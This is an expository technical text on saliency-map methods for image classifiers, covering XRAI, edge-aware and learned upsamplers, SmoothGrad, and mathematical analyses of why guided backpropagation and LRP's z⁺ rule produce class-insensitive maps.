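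The products can still be correct. In a linear model with random weights, bright pixels contribute to the output and black ones don't, so a correct map of contributions looks like a noisy copy of the image. The outline of a bird or digit in the map is therefore not evidence that the model has learned to recognise it. The model controls the sign of each nonzero score and part of its size.

### Averaging over regions

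XRAI, by Kapishnikov and colleagues, starts from integrated gradients but ranks whole regions, because they had found that the attributions of single pixels can be unreliable. In a simulation with two-pixel images, they defined a score that is 1 when both pixels have a brightness of 127. At the other points of a grid of brightness values, the score is random but at most 0.5, and it is interpolated smoothly between points. Changing either pixel slightly from 127 makes the score drop sharply, so both matter equally. But integrated gradients sometimes gave one of them an attribution of zero, because the result depended on the random scores along the path from black. The sum of the two attributions can't be zero, because completeness fixes it at 1 minus the score for black.

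XRAI takes advantage of this in four steps:

1. It divides the image into segments of similar colour with a standard graph-based algorithm, and repeats this with six settings that give smaller or larger segments. It discards segments of fewer than 20 pixels and widens the rest by 5 pixels so that they include the edges around them.
2. It computes integrated gradients from a black and from a white baseline.
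3. Starting with an empty mask, it averages the scores in each segment over the pixels that the mask doesn't yet cover, and adds the segment with the highest average.
4. It repeats the third step until the mask covers the image or no segments remain. Pixels that entered earlier rank higher.

The six segmentations overlap, so the result depends less on any one setting. The published results used a slightly different average, taken over the segment and the existing mask together, but Kapishnikov and colleagues note that the version above can work better.

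In the following example, one segmentation divides eight pixels into 1–2, 3–6 and 7–8, and another divides them into 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| XRAI rank | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Segment 1–2 has the highest average, 3, and goes first. Pixels 3 and 4, the rest of segment 1–4, go next because their average of 2 is higher than the 1.5 of segment 3–6. Pixels 5 and 6 follow, and 7 and 8 come last. Pixel 1 ends up above pixel 4, although integrated gradients gave pixel 1 a score of 0 and pixel 4 a score of 4. If the classifier changed and pixel 7 became the most important, the ranking would change too, but pixels 7 and 8 would still move together because the photograph determines where the boundaries between regions can fall.

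The white baseline lets even black pixels receive attribution. With brightness between 0 and 1, a pixel's distances to black and to white always add up to 1, so Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that every pixel gets an equal chance to contribute. But that argument uses absolute distances, and signed attributions can cancel. If the two signed maps are added, a linear model with weight w gives a pixel of brightness x an attribution of wx + w(x − 1) = w(2x − 1), which is zero for mid-grey. So adding the white baseline doesn't always remove the dependence on brightness.

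On ImageNet photographs with object outlines, XRAI reached an area under the curve of 0.836 for locating the object, against 0.729 for integrated gradients with the same two baselines and 0.742 for Grad-CAM. Segments that follow object edges would help with this task even if the classifier used only part of the object. Kapishnikov and colleagues also blurred each image, restored pixels in order of their importance in each map, and recorded the classifier's accuracy as more detail was restored. With ResNet50, XRAI scored 0.728 and Grad-CAM 0.727. A map of edges that used no model scored 0.552, above the gradient map (0.532) and gradient times input (0.392), so a good score on this test does not prove that a map came from the classifier.

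To show that XRAI depends on the model, the XRAI paper relies mainly on an argument. XRAI builds on integrated gradients, so if those depend on the model, XRAI does too. The paper also visually compares digit classifiers trained on true and random labels, but the maps it shows are integrated gradients with two baselines, before any regions are added. The argument is sound for the ranking of regions but doesn't apply to their outlines, which are the most noticeable feature of an XRAI map.

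The regions can also come from the network. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, object that segments based on colour may follow edges that are irrelevant to the prediction. (A superpixel is a small group of neighbouring pixels treated as one unit.) They enlarge the feature maps from several layers of a classifier to the size of the image, then use k-means to cluster the pixels by their activations in all of these maps. In a photograph of a person beside a car, two colour-based algorithms cut out parts of the person, while clustering the activations of a classifier that had no class for people grouped the person with the wheels. This grouping depended on the settings as well as the classifier. With ten groups instead of five, the person got a separate region, and with only the earliest layer, the regions again followed the edges in the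 photograph.

Averaging existing maps over these regions made them better at locating birds at a strict threshold, where a predicted box must overlap the true one by 70%. For Grad-CAM++, the success rate rose from 9.9% to 31.0%, while colour-based superpixels raised it by only 1.1 points. Colour-based regions did better in a masking test, which deletes the lowest-scoring pixels first and measures how well the class score is preserved. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score back in shares instead of derivatives. It scored 25.1 by itself, 61.3 with regions from the network and 69.3 with regions from colour alone, so a high score on this test does not show that the regions came from the model.

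General-purpose segmentation networks such as Segment Anything can also supply the regions for a method like XRAI. Their outlines usually follow whole objects more closely than colour-based segments do. However, these outlines come from a second network and would be the same for every classifier.

### Moving boundaries to the nearest edge

A Grad-CAM map has too few positions to show an outline, and ordinary interpolation blurs the transition from one position to the next. Edge-aware filters use the full-size photograph as a guide. Joint bilateral upsampling computes the value at pixel x as a weighted average of nearby coarse values, with weights

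w(x, t) ∝ exp( −‖x − cₜ‖² / 2σₛ² − ‖g(x) − gₜ‖² / 2σᵣ² )

Here cₜ is the centre of coarse cell t, g(x) is the colour of the photograph at x, and gₜ is the photograph's average colour in that cell. The first term favours cells close to x, and the second favours cells of similar colour. The settings σₛ and σᵣ control how strictly each condition applies.

Suppose the model's score is 0.8 at position 0 and 0.2 at position 4, and the photograph is bright at positions 0 to 2 and dark at positions 3 and 4. For simplicity, each coarse cell takes the brightness at its own position.

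| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain interpolation | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Strict edge-aware filter | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Same filter, model scores swapped | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Same filter, both model scores 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The filtered map has a clean boundary between positions 2 and 3, and it stays there when a different model reverses the scores. The model supplied only two numbers, four positions apart, and they don't determine where between them the change occurs. But the filter can't create a difference that the coarse map lacks. All the weights are positive and sum to 1, so the result stays between the lowest and highest coarse scores, and where these are equal, the edge in the photograph has no effect on the filtered map.

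The strength of the effect depends on σᵣ. Position 2 is equally far from both scores, so only brightness affects their relative weights. With σᵣ = 0.25, the score with dissimilar brightness gets about 0.03% of the weight, and the result is 0.80. With σᵣ = 1, the result is 0.57. As σᵣ grows, the result approaches 0.5, the value given by plain interpolation.

The guided filter reaches a similar result by fitting a straight line. Within each small window it approximates the blurred map p by a multiple of the guide plus a constant, p ≈ a·g + b, where

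a = cov(g, p) / (var(g) + ε) and b = p̄ − a·ḡ

The guided filter then averages a and b over all windows that contain a pixel and computes the pixel's new value from these averages. If one window covers all five positions above and ε is zero, a is 0.375 and b is 0.275. The output is 0.65 at the bright positions and 0.275 at the dark ones, which are the averages of the interpolated scores on each side. Inside a window, the output is a rescaled copy of the photograph, so a scratch or stripe there can also appear in the map. A larger ε weakens this copying. Unlike the bilateral filter, the guided filter can produce values outside the original range.

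*From Tokens to Pixels* (Fromme, Markowski and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately these filters place boundaries in a network's internal features, though not in saliency maps. On a colour chart with precisely known borders, bilateral upsampling raised a boundary-overlap score from 13% to 67% and narrowed the blurred zone from 38 pixels to 4. On images of tissue, the setting that worked best on the chart also copied texture, reflections and noise from the guide image. Sharpened Grad-CAM maps of medical images could pick up the same details, and a reader could not tell them from the model's findings.

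### Upsamplers that learn where to put the scores

Recent methods replace the fixed formula with a trained network. *JAFAR* (Couairon, Chambon and colleagues, 2025) still outputs a weighted average of the coarse features of the network under study, but an attention mechanism sets the weights by comparing a description of each pixel with a description of each coarse cell. The pixel's description comes from the photograph, and the cell's comes from a shrunken photograph combined with the coarse features. During training, JAFAR receives features from a reduced image and learns to reproduce those that the same network computes from a larger one. This ties the result to the network more closely than a colour filter does, at least for the enlargements of up to four times used in training.

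Couairon and colleagues applied their upsampler to Grad-CAM and scored the maps with ADCC, which combines three measures. Average drop is how much the classifier's confidence falls, on average, when it receives only the highlighted part of the image. Coherency measures whether that part alone produces a similar map. Complexity is the average strength of the map, and lower is better.

| Upsampling of Grad-CAM | Average drop | Coherency | Complexity | ADCC |
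|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (bilinear) interpolation | 19.0 | 88.8 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| JAFAR | 17.4 | 91.4 | 44.1 | 73.3 |

ADCC is the harmonic mean of coherency, 100 minus the drop, and 100 minus complexity. If JAFAR's map had kept the complexity of the interpolated one, its score would have been about 62.5, so nearly all of the 11.6-point gain comes from highlighting less of the image. The smaller highlighted areas did keep useful content. When the classifier was given only the highlighted part, its confidence rose for 30.9% of images, up from 18.5% with the interpolated maps. This is some evidence of fidelity, but the main experiments don't include a test that changes the classifier's weights and keeps the photograph the same. Such a test would show how much of the sharpness comes from the model and how much from the image.

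In *AnyUp*, Wimmer, Truong and colleagues (2025) designed an upsampler that works with networks it wasn't trained on. Their main experiments don't cover Grad-CAM, but the team did test whether the enlarged features keep their meaning. They took a simple segmentation classifier trained on the original coarse features and applied it to the enlarged ones. Its overlap score was 40.8% with AnyUp, 39.7% with plain interpolation and only 4.3% with LoftUp, a competing method. LoftUp also produces sharp maps, so sharpness alone is a poor guide to whether an upsampler has preserved the features.

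Wimmer and colleagues also removed the coarse features from the calculation of the weights, so that only colour and position determined where each feature went. In a related segmentation test, the overlap score fell only from 62.16% to 61.97%. The content still came from the network's features, but the layout came almost entirely from the photograph.

*PixelUp* (Singh, Nihal and Hoskere, 2027) adds a third source of information: a second, pretrained vision network. The method computes the weights from the photograph and this second network, and uses the network under study only for the values to be averaged. Removing the second network lowered the average segmentation score in the paper's tests by a substantial 3.3 points. Using a second network is an advantage for segmentation, but a saliency map sharpened this way could show the exact outline of an object that the second network distinguishes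 from its surroundings and the classifier doesn't. The main experiments test segmentation and depth estimation, but not Grad-CAM.

### Smoothness without an edge map

Some methods assume that a good explanation is smooth but take no edges from the photograph. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, learn a mask m for each image that is 1 where a pixel stays and 0 where, for example, a blurred version replaces it. They look for the mask with the lowest value of

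S(masked image) + λ₁ · Σ (1 − m) + λ₂ · Σ |∇m|^β

The first term rewards masks that lower the class score, the second penalises the area removed, and the third penalises differences between neighbouring mask values. Suppose that removing pixels 1 and 3 out of four lowers the score to 0.10, while removing pixels 1 and 2 lowers it only to 0.20. Both masks remove the same area, so the area term can be left out of the comparison. The scattered mask (0, 1, 0, 1) changes value three times and the compact mask (0, 0, 1, 1) once. With β = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, their totals are 0.40 and 0.30, so the method returns the compact mask and highlights pixel 2 instead of pixel 3. With λ₂ = 0.02, the totals are 0.16 and 0.22, so it returns the scattered mask.

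Fong and Vedaldi use this penalty for more than appearance, because without it the search tends to find fine patterns that disrupt the network but match nothing recognisable in the photograph. The penalty rules out these patterns, but it also keeps the map from showing any scattered pixels the network really does rely on. The classifier still has to respond to each candidate mask, so it influences the map more directly than it would if a filter were applied to a finished map.

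SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed to reduce speckle, averages the gradient maps of N noisy copies of the image:

M = (1/N) · Σ ∂S(x + noise)/∂x

Each map that SmoothGrad averages is a true gradient. For a linear model, every map equals the weights, so the average does too and doesn't depend on the photograph. For the single ReLU f = max(0, x₁ − x₂), the gradient jumped from (1, −1) at (0.51, 0.50) to (0, 0) at (0.49, 0.50). With noise of standard deviation 0.1 on each input, the unit is active in about 53% of the noisy copies at the first point and 47% at the second. SmoothGrad therefore gives about (0.53, −0.53) and (0.47, −0.47), and the jump almost disappears. The result describes the model's average behaviour in an area around the image, and the noise level the user chooses determines the size of that area.

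A SmoothGrad map can still show edges, even though no edge map is added to it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that when the network's weights are randomized, the map changes a great deal but looks like the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise. This is partly because the true gradient depends on which ReLUs are active, and the pattern of active units repeats from pixel to pixel in uniform areas of the photograph but changes at edges. The outlines come from the architecture acting on the image.

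### The case for using a prior

People can use a map only if they can read it, and Kapishnikov and colleagues cite earlier work that found regions easier to understand than scattered pixels. Averaging over regions can also make a map more faithful. In their two-pixel simulation, the sum of the two pixels' scores was more reliable than either score alone, and showing only sums avoids implying a precision that the pixel scores don't have.

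The conclusions a reader can safely draw depend on which properties of the scores the prior preserves. Averaging scores within a region keeps the region's total, so a comparison of two regions still reflects the model. A bilateral filter keeps the range of the scores but not their total. In the example above, the five interpolated values sum to 2.5 and the filtered ones to 2.8, because the bright area is larger. Multiplying by the input preserves neither the order nor the relative size of the gradients, although it may give better estimates of contributions. XRAI's ranking keeps only the order of the regions, not the sizes of the scores.

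A prior like this is defensible if its user declares it and shows what it changed. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the input multiplier, and the same comparison works for a filter or a segmentation. A reader who sees only the filtered row might conclude that the model had located the edge between positions 2 and 3. Showing the two original scores next to that row lets the reader see that the model distinguished one end of the image from the other.

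## Mathematical analysis: guided backpropagation approximately redraws the image

Filters and segmentations are designed to add edges to a saliency map. A convolutional network can also add them without any image prior, and guided backpropagation can turn the map into a rough copy of the photograph. A short calculation shows why this happens in networks with random weights.

### Edges from a single filter

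Adebayo and colleagues analysed a very small network that slides one 3 by 3 filter across a grey image, applies a ReLU at every position and adds up the results. The same calculation works on a single row of pixels and a filter with three weights. The unit at position j receives

zⱼ = w₋₁xⱼ₋₁ + w₀xⱼ + w₁xⱼ₊₁

and the score is S = Σ max(0, zⱼ). Every unit counts towards the score with a weight of 1, so a pixel's derivative is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units.

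This example applies the filter (−1, 2, −1) to a row that is dark on the left and bright on the right, with the slope of the ReLU set to zero at z = 0. The filter stays inside the row, so only pixels 2 to 5 have a unit centred on them.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input z to the unit | – | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Gradient map | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

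Only unit 4 is active, so the map has the filter's weights at pixels 3, 4 and 5. With the opposite filter, (1, −2, 1), only unit 3 is active and the map is (0, 1, −2, 1, 0, 0). The first network responds to pixels brighter than their neighbours and the second to darker ones, yet both maps are zero except around the same edge.

Adebayo and colleagues count a unit with z = 0 as active. In a long row, each pixel in a flat area then receives −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, and the one inactive unit, just left of the edge, leaves the values 1, −2 and 1 at the three pixels centred on it. The map still marks the edge because the pattern of active units changes there. Adebayo and colleagues suggested that stacked layers might behave similarly, but did not prove it.

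The edges in these maps are accurate. Raising pixel 4 slightly does raise the first network's score by twice as much. The guided rule would not change these maps, because the signal arriving at every unit is 1. To explain why guided maps look so much cleaner than gradient maps, we need a network with many filters and signals of both signs.

### How random filters add up to a picture

Nie and colleagues studied a network with one convolutional layer of N filters, a ReLU, and a final layer that computes the class scores. They drew every weight at random from a normal distribution with mean zero, so the network had learned nothing. Let y be one patch of the image, written as a list of numbers, and wᵢ the weights of the i-th filter. Vᵢ is the weight that connects this filter's unit at this patch to the class score. The backward pass returns to the patch

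Gradient: Σ Vᵢ · 1[wᵢ·y > 0] · wᵢ

Guided backpropagation: Σ max(0, Vᵢ) · 1[wᵢ·y > 0] · wᵢ

The map puts each patch's sum back in its place and adds the sums where patches overlap.

Suppose the patch has two pixels, y = (2, 1), and the eight filters are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, −1) and their opposites. The first four filters have a positive dot product with the patch and are active, while their opposites are inactive. With the signals below, the sums are exact.

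| Active filter | Signal, class A | Signal, class B |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −3 |
| (0, 1) | −3 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 1 |
| **Gradient** | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| **Guided backpropagation** | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |

The gradients for the two classes are opposites. The guided results are identical, and both equal the patch.

With random signals and only eight filters, the match would be rougher, but it improves as the number of filters grows. We can split each filter into a part that points along the patch and a part at right angles to it. An active filter always has a positive part along the patch, because that is what makes wᵢ·y positive. The part at right angles is equally likely to point either way, so it averages out. If the weights have standard deviation c and inactive filters count as zero, the average is

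E( 1[w·y > 0] · w ) = (c / √(2π)) · y / ‖y‖

where ‖y‖ is the length of the patch, the square root of the sum of its squared values. (The constant in the published proof is different, but this has no effect on a map that is rescaled afterwards.)

Guided backpropagation multiplies each active filter by max(0, Vᵢ), which is never negative, so the parts along the patch add up. Their sum grows in proportion to the number of filters, N, while the random remainder grows only in proportion to √N. Four times as many filters therefore make the picture four times as strong but the noise only twice as strong. In the true gradient, Vᵢ is negative as often as it is positive, so the parts along the patch also cancel and only noise remains. DeconvNet keeps positive signals whether or not the unit was active, so in the example it averages over all eight filters and gives (0, 0).

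Nie and colleagues state these results as two theorems. With enough filters, the guided map approximates the image whichever class score it starts from, while the gradient and DeconvNet maps approximate Gaussian noise. The gradient map should look like noise, because the network's score depends on random weights.

### A copy with evened-out brightness

The average in the formula is the patch divided by its length. Nie and colleagues derive the same expression in their appendix, then assume that all patches have the same length, which lets them replace the map with the image. Real photographs violate this assumption because a bright patch is longer than a dark one.

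A row of eight pixels shows the effect. The filters cover two pixels at a time, and each patch contributes its values divided by its length.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Expected guided map | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.95 | 1.68 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The two end pixels score low because only one patch covers each of them. Elsewhere, the dark and bright areas get the same score, although one is four times as bright as the other, and only the edge between them is visible. The proof therefore supports a somewhat weaker claim than the theorem. The map keeps the pattern inside each patch but evens out the brightness between patches, so it preserves outlines and texture better than light and shade. The map is insensitive to class even without the assumption of equal lengths, because no term in the expected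 map involves the class.

Nie and colleagues also thank Leon Sixt for finding an error in the proof of this theorem, but they do not describe the error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) later analysed a wider range of modified backpropagation methods in *When Explanations Lie*. They report that their results agree with the analysis by Nie and colleagues, so the error does not seem to have undermined the main conclusion.

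### Small filters, max-pooling and depth

The number of filters needed for a good copy depends on the size of the patch. Ignoring some slowly growing factors, Nie and colleagues give an upper bound of roughly p/ε², where p is the number of values in a patch and ε is the permitted error. A 3 by 3 patch with three colour channels has 27 values, so for an error of 0.1 the bound is on the order of a thousand filters. In a fully connected network, every unit takes the whole image as input. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so the same formula gives about 15 million hidden units.

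They tested this with a photograph of a tabby cat. In a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, the guided map showed the cat, while the gradient and DeconvNet maps were noise. In a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units, all three maps were noise. Even when they shrank the photograph to 64 by 64 pixels and used 70,000 hidden units, the fully connected network gave a worse picture than a convolutional one with 64 filters. The effect therefore needs small filters as well as the backward ReLU. The convolutional network needed far fewer filters than the bound suggests, perhaps because a viewer can recognise a cat through a lot of noise.

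DeconvNet produced a recognisable cat when Nie and colleagues added max-pooling to the random convolutional network. Max-pooling sends each block's signal back to the unit that had the largest output, and since inactive units output zero, that unit is nearly always active. If the four units in a 2 by 2 block were independent and each were active half the time, all four would be inactive in only one block in 16. Using the recorded positions of the maxima therefore has much the same effect as the missing condition that a unit must have been active, and DeconvNet starts to behave like guided backpropagation. This would also explain why Springenberg and colleagues got no sharp structure with DeconvNet from the higher layers of a network without max-pooling.

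The substitution introduces two errors. When a whole block is inactive, max-pooling still selects one of its units, whose filter points away from the patch. It also drops active units that are not the largest in their block. Adding filters doesn't remove these errors, and Nie and colleagues suspect that the errors cause the texture-like artifacts in DeconvNet maps.

Adding layers changes this result little. In a deep random network, the signal that reaches a first-layer unit is a sum of many terms with random weights, so it is also approximately normal with mean zero. It can therefore replace Vᵢ in the argument above, and the first layer's filters still redraw the image. This step assumes wide layers and treats the pattern of active units as independent of any single weight. The experiment supports it, since in a VGG-16 with random weights the guided and DeconvNet maps reproduced even fine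 details of the photograph, while the gradient map was noise.

### What training changes

The theorem doesn't cover trained networks, because their filters no longer point in all directions. Many filters in the first layer of a trained image classifier respond to edges, so a patch of plain sky or wall may activate none of them and receive no signal in the backward pass. Later convolutional layers remove more patches. The map therefore redraws only the patches that a chain of active units connects to the class score. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery.

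This makes the guided map more selective than an edge filter. Nie and colleagues compared guided maps from a trained VGG-16 with the output of a filter that subtracts the value of each pixel's left neighbour from its own. The two looked very similar at first glance, but the filter marked every horizontal change in brightness, while the guided maps left out parts of the background.

To find out which layers do the selecting, they used VGG-16 networks with some trained and some random layers. When they kept the trained weights up to a certain layer and randomized everything above it, more of the background disappeared the more convolutional layers they kept. Once the network was trained up to the first layer of the fifth convolutional block, the map looked almost the same whether the fully connected layers were trained or random. They also randomized one layer at a time:

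| Random layer | Guided map |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | Blurred |
| First layer of the third block | Clean, with much of the background |
| First layer of the fifth block | Clean, without the background |

So the guided map does depend on the model, especially its early layers. It hardly depends on the fully connected layers, which combine the features into scores for particular classes. Nie and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they describe the maps as unrelated to the network's decisions. A map that leaves out a wall or the sky may still be faithful. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that if the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should give that pixel a low score whether the upper layers are trained or random.

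Nie and colleagues also argue that the map hardly depends on the class. They took two units at random from the first fully connected layer of the trained VGG-16 and found that the histograms of their weights were very similar. From this they inferred that the guided maps of any two units in that layer are almost the same. The class only sets the weights in an average of these maps, and because none of the weights is negative, the result is almost the same map whatever the weights are.

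Similar histograms don't guarantee similar maps, because a histogram records which weights occur but not where. The weights (1, −1, 2) and (2, 1, −1) have the same histogram and can produce different maps. With thousands of inputs, the differences may largely average out, as they do in the random network, but Nie and colleagues don't prove this. They also found broadly similar maps in ResNet-50, with an extra grid-like texture that they tentatively attribute to the network's skip connections.

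The effect of training on what a layer retains may also depend on the network. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures how well a probe can recover image patches from pretrained and random convolutional layers, and finds that the difference between the two varies across models. The study doesn't examine saliency maps, but it is a reason to be cautious about generalising from VGG-16.

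### Do the maps differ between classes?

Nie and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet images to measure how much the maps depend on the class. For each image they picked two class scores at random, drew a map for each and computed the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both the random and the trained VGG-16. This supports the claim that the guided maps barely change with the class. It is weaker evidence that the gradient maps are informative about the class, because two unrelated noise maps would also be far apart (about 1.4 if each is scaled to length 1). Sixt and colleagues used structural similarity to compare guided maps for the correct class and a random one on 200 images, and also found them almost identical.

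Nie and colleagues also imperceptibly changed the pixels of a panda photograph so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same. A method that redraws the image would behave like this, because the image had hardly changed. This result comes from one photograph, though, and they compared the maps by eye.

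Two years before the theorem, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, noticed the same insensitivity and traced it to the information about the image that the backward pass uses. The backward pass starts from the unit whose response the user wants to explain and uses a record from the forward pass of which ReLUs were active and where each maximum was. Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the record from one photograph fixed and replaced the most active unit with a random one, and then with a random positive mixture of all units. The pictures barely changed, especially when the backward pass started from a deep layer.

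The record contains a lot of information about the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct images from a classifier's output together with parts of the record. Reconstructions that used the positions of the maxima had a 36% lower error than those that used which ReLUs were active, and using both lowered the error by another 15%. They compared the record to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes where the waves that make up an image rise and fall. An image rebuilt with the correct phase and random wave strengths still shows its edges. They also compared eight backward rules and found that the edges appeared only when the rule included the backward ReLU.

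Mahendran and Vedaldi saw little change between units for the plain gradient too, whereas Nie and colleagues consider the plain gradient sensitive to the class. The studies used different networks for this test, AlexNet and VGG-16, and compared maps in different ways. Two gradient maps can look like the same fuzzy blob even if many of their pixels have opposite signs, which would make the numerical distance between them large.

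A map that ignores the class can still help locate an object. Mahendran and Vedaldi used maps from AlexNet to start a segmentation algorithm and tested the resulting outlines on 4,276 ImageNet images. The overlap with hand-drawn outlines was 57.1% for the gradient and 55.6% for their version of guided backpropagation, compared with 48.3% for DeconvNet and 46.3% for a fixed blob in the centre of the image. The guided map therefore contains information about which part of the image the network responds to, but its much sharper lines gave no advantage over the gradient.

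### Class information left in guided maps

By the theorem, guided maps for two classes are approximately equal, but they can still differ slightly. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks*, looked for such differences in a VGG-16 fine-tuned on photographs with several labelled objects. They drew a guided map for each object's class and compared the maps in pairs. The two maps in a pair had nearly the same nonzero pixels, as Nie and colleagues would predict. But their average values differed by 0 to 80% of the larger average, which the usual rescaling hides in heatmaps.

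A difference in averages alone does not show where the evidence for a class lies. The guided maps of the earlier three-unit network, (1, 0) and (3, 0), mark the same pixel, although their averages differ by 67% of the larger one. To find differences in location, Gu and Tresp divided each map by its total, subtracted one map from the other and kept the positive values. Suppose the guided maps for a dog and a cat are as follows.

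| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided map, dog | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Guided map, cat | 0 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Share of total, dog | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Share of total, cat | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Dog minus cat, positive part | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Cat minus dog, positive part | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

Both original maps peak at pixel 3. Subtraction removes what they share and shows that pixel 3 favours the dog, while pixels 2 and 4 favour the cat. In colour images, Gu and Tresp treated the red, green and blue channels separately, because a class that relied less on one channel could otherwise lose all its information there. They did not divide by the largest value, because it is often an outlier. The differences left after subtraction are small, so the scaling can affect which pixels appear in the result.

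They tested the subtracted maps on images that an attack had altered to mislead VGG-16. If a map marks the pixels responsible for the wrong answer, disturbing those pixels should help the network classify the image correctly. Disturbing the pixels marked by the subtracted maps restored more accuracy than disturbing those marked by existing methods. In one example, the network mistook a vulture for a kite after the attack, and the highlighted area moved from the bird's head to its wings. The ordinary guided maps showed all the prominent features of an image both before and after an attack.

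This is better evidence than the difference in averages because it depends on where the scores fall. It also fits the mathematics, which predicts that the copy of the photograph will dominate the guided map but allows the class to have some effect. To see that effect, a user has to draw a second map for a rival class and subtract it, which removes most of the clean picture that made guided backpropagation attractive.

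## Mathematical analysis: why later layers lose their influence

Some popular versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, also produce nearly the same map for every class, even though LRP doesn't redraw the image as guided backpropagation does. Sixt and colleagues traced this to a property of matrix multiplication. If every layer passes back only positive amounts, the layers near the pixels determine the pattern of the map, and the layers that separate the classes can do little more than change its strength.

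### Shares instead of derivatives

LRP starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below. Each unit divides its share, called its relevance, among the units below it, and so on down to the pixels. Let aᵢ be the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ the weight that connects it to unit j in the next layer up. The product aᵢwᵢⱼ is unit i's contribution to the input of unit j. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to these contributions:

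Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ ) · Rⱼ

The fractions for each unit j add up to 1, so total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from any share that goes to bias terms. This property is called conservation. In a network of linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, the basic rule gives the same map as gradient times input, including the speckle.

The rule can also produce very large numbers. Suppose a unit with a relevance of 1 receives contributions of 6, 4 and −9. They add up to 1, so the three inputs get relevances of 6, 4 and −9. If the last contribution were −9.9, the sum would be 0.1 and the relevances would be 60, 40 and −99. In practice, software adds a small number ε to the denominator, which absorbs some of the relevance.

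The z⁺ rule avoids the problem by counting only positive contributions. With [u]⁺ = max(0, u), it is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( [aᵢwᵢⱼ]⁺ / Σₖ [aₖwₖⱼ]⁺ ) · Rⱼ

Excitation Backprop uses the same rule, and so does Deep Taylor Decomposition for layers that follow a ReLU. Other versions of LRP keep some of the negative part. The αβ rule computes the positive and negative shares separately, multiplies them by α and β respectively, and subtracts the second from the first, with α − β = 1. The γ rule replaces each weight w with w + γ[w]⁺, which makes the positive weights larger before the division. The table shows the results of these rules for the contributions 6, 4 and −9, with activations of 1.

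| Rule | First input | Second input | Third input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | 4 | −9 |
| αβ with α = 5, β = 4 | 3 | 2 | −4 |
| γ = 0.25 | 2.14 | 1.43 | −2.57 |
| αβ with α = 2, β = 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | −1 |
| z⁺ (α = 1, β = 0) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 1, so conservation alone can't tell us which rule to use.

### Why a product of non-negative matrices loses the class

For a given image, the z⁺ rule at each layer multiplies the relevance from above by a matrix with no negative entries. The backward pass is therefore the product Z₁Z₂…Zₙv, where Z₁ belongs to the layer nearest the pixels and v selects the class.

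Multiplying a non-negative matrix by a non-negative vector adds the matrix's columns together with non-negative weights, so the result points in a direction between the columns. Each further matrix replaces the columns with mixtures of the previous ones, so the range of possible directions can only shrink. Sixt and colleagues proved that this range shrinks to a single direction in an infinite product if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. The product then has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of one vector.

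We can see this by using the same matrix for every layer and starting class A from (1, 0) and class B from (0, 1). The cosine in the table is 1 when the two maps point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Layers | [[2, 1], [1, 1]]: A and B | Cosine | [[1, −1], [1, 1]]: A and B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) and (1, 1) | 0.949 | (1, 1) and (−1, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | (5, 3) and (3, 2) | 0.9989 | (0, 2) and (−2, 0) | 0 |
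| 3 | (13, 8) and (8, 5) | 0.99998 | (−2, 2) and (−2, −2) | 0 |

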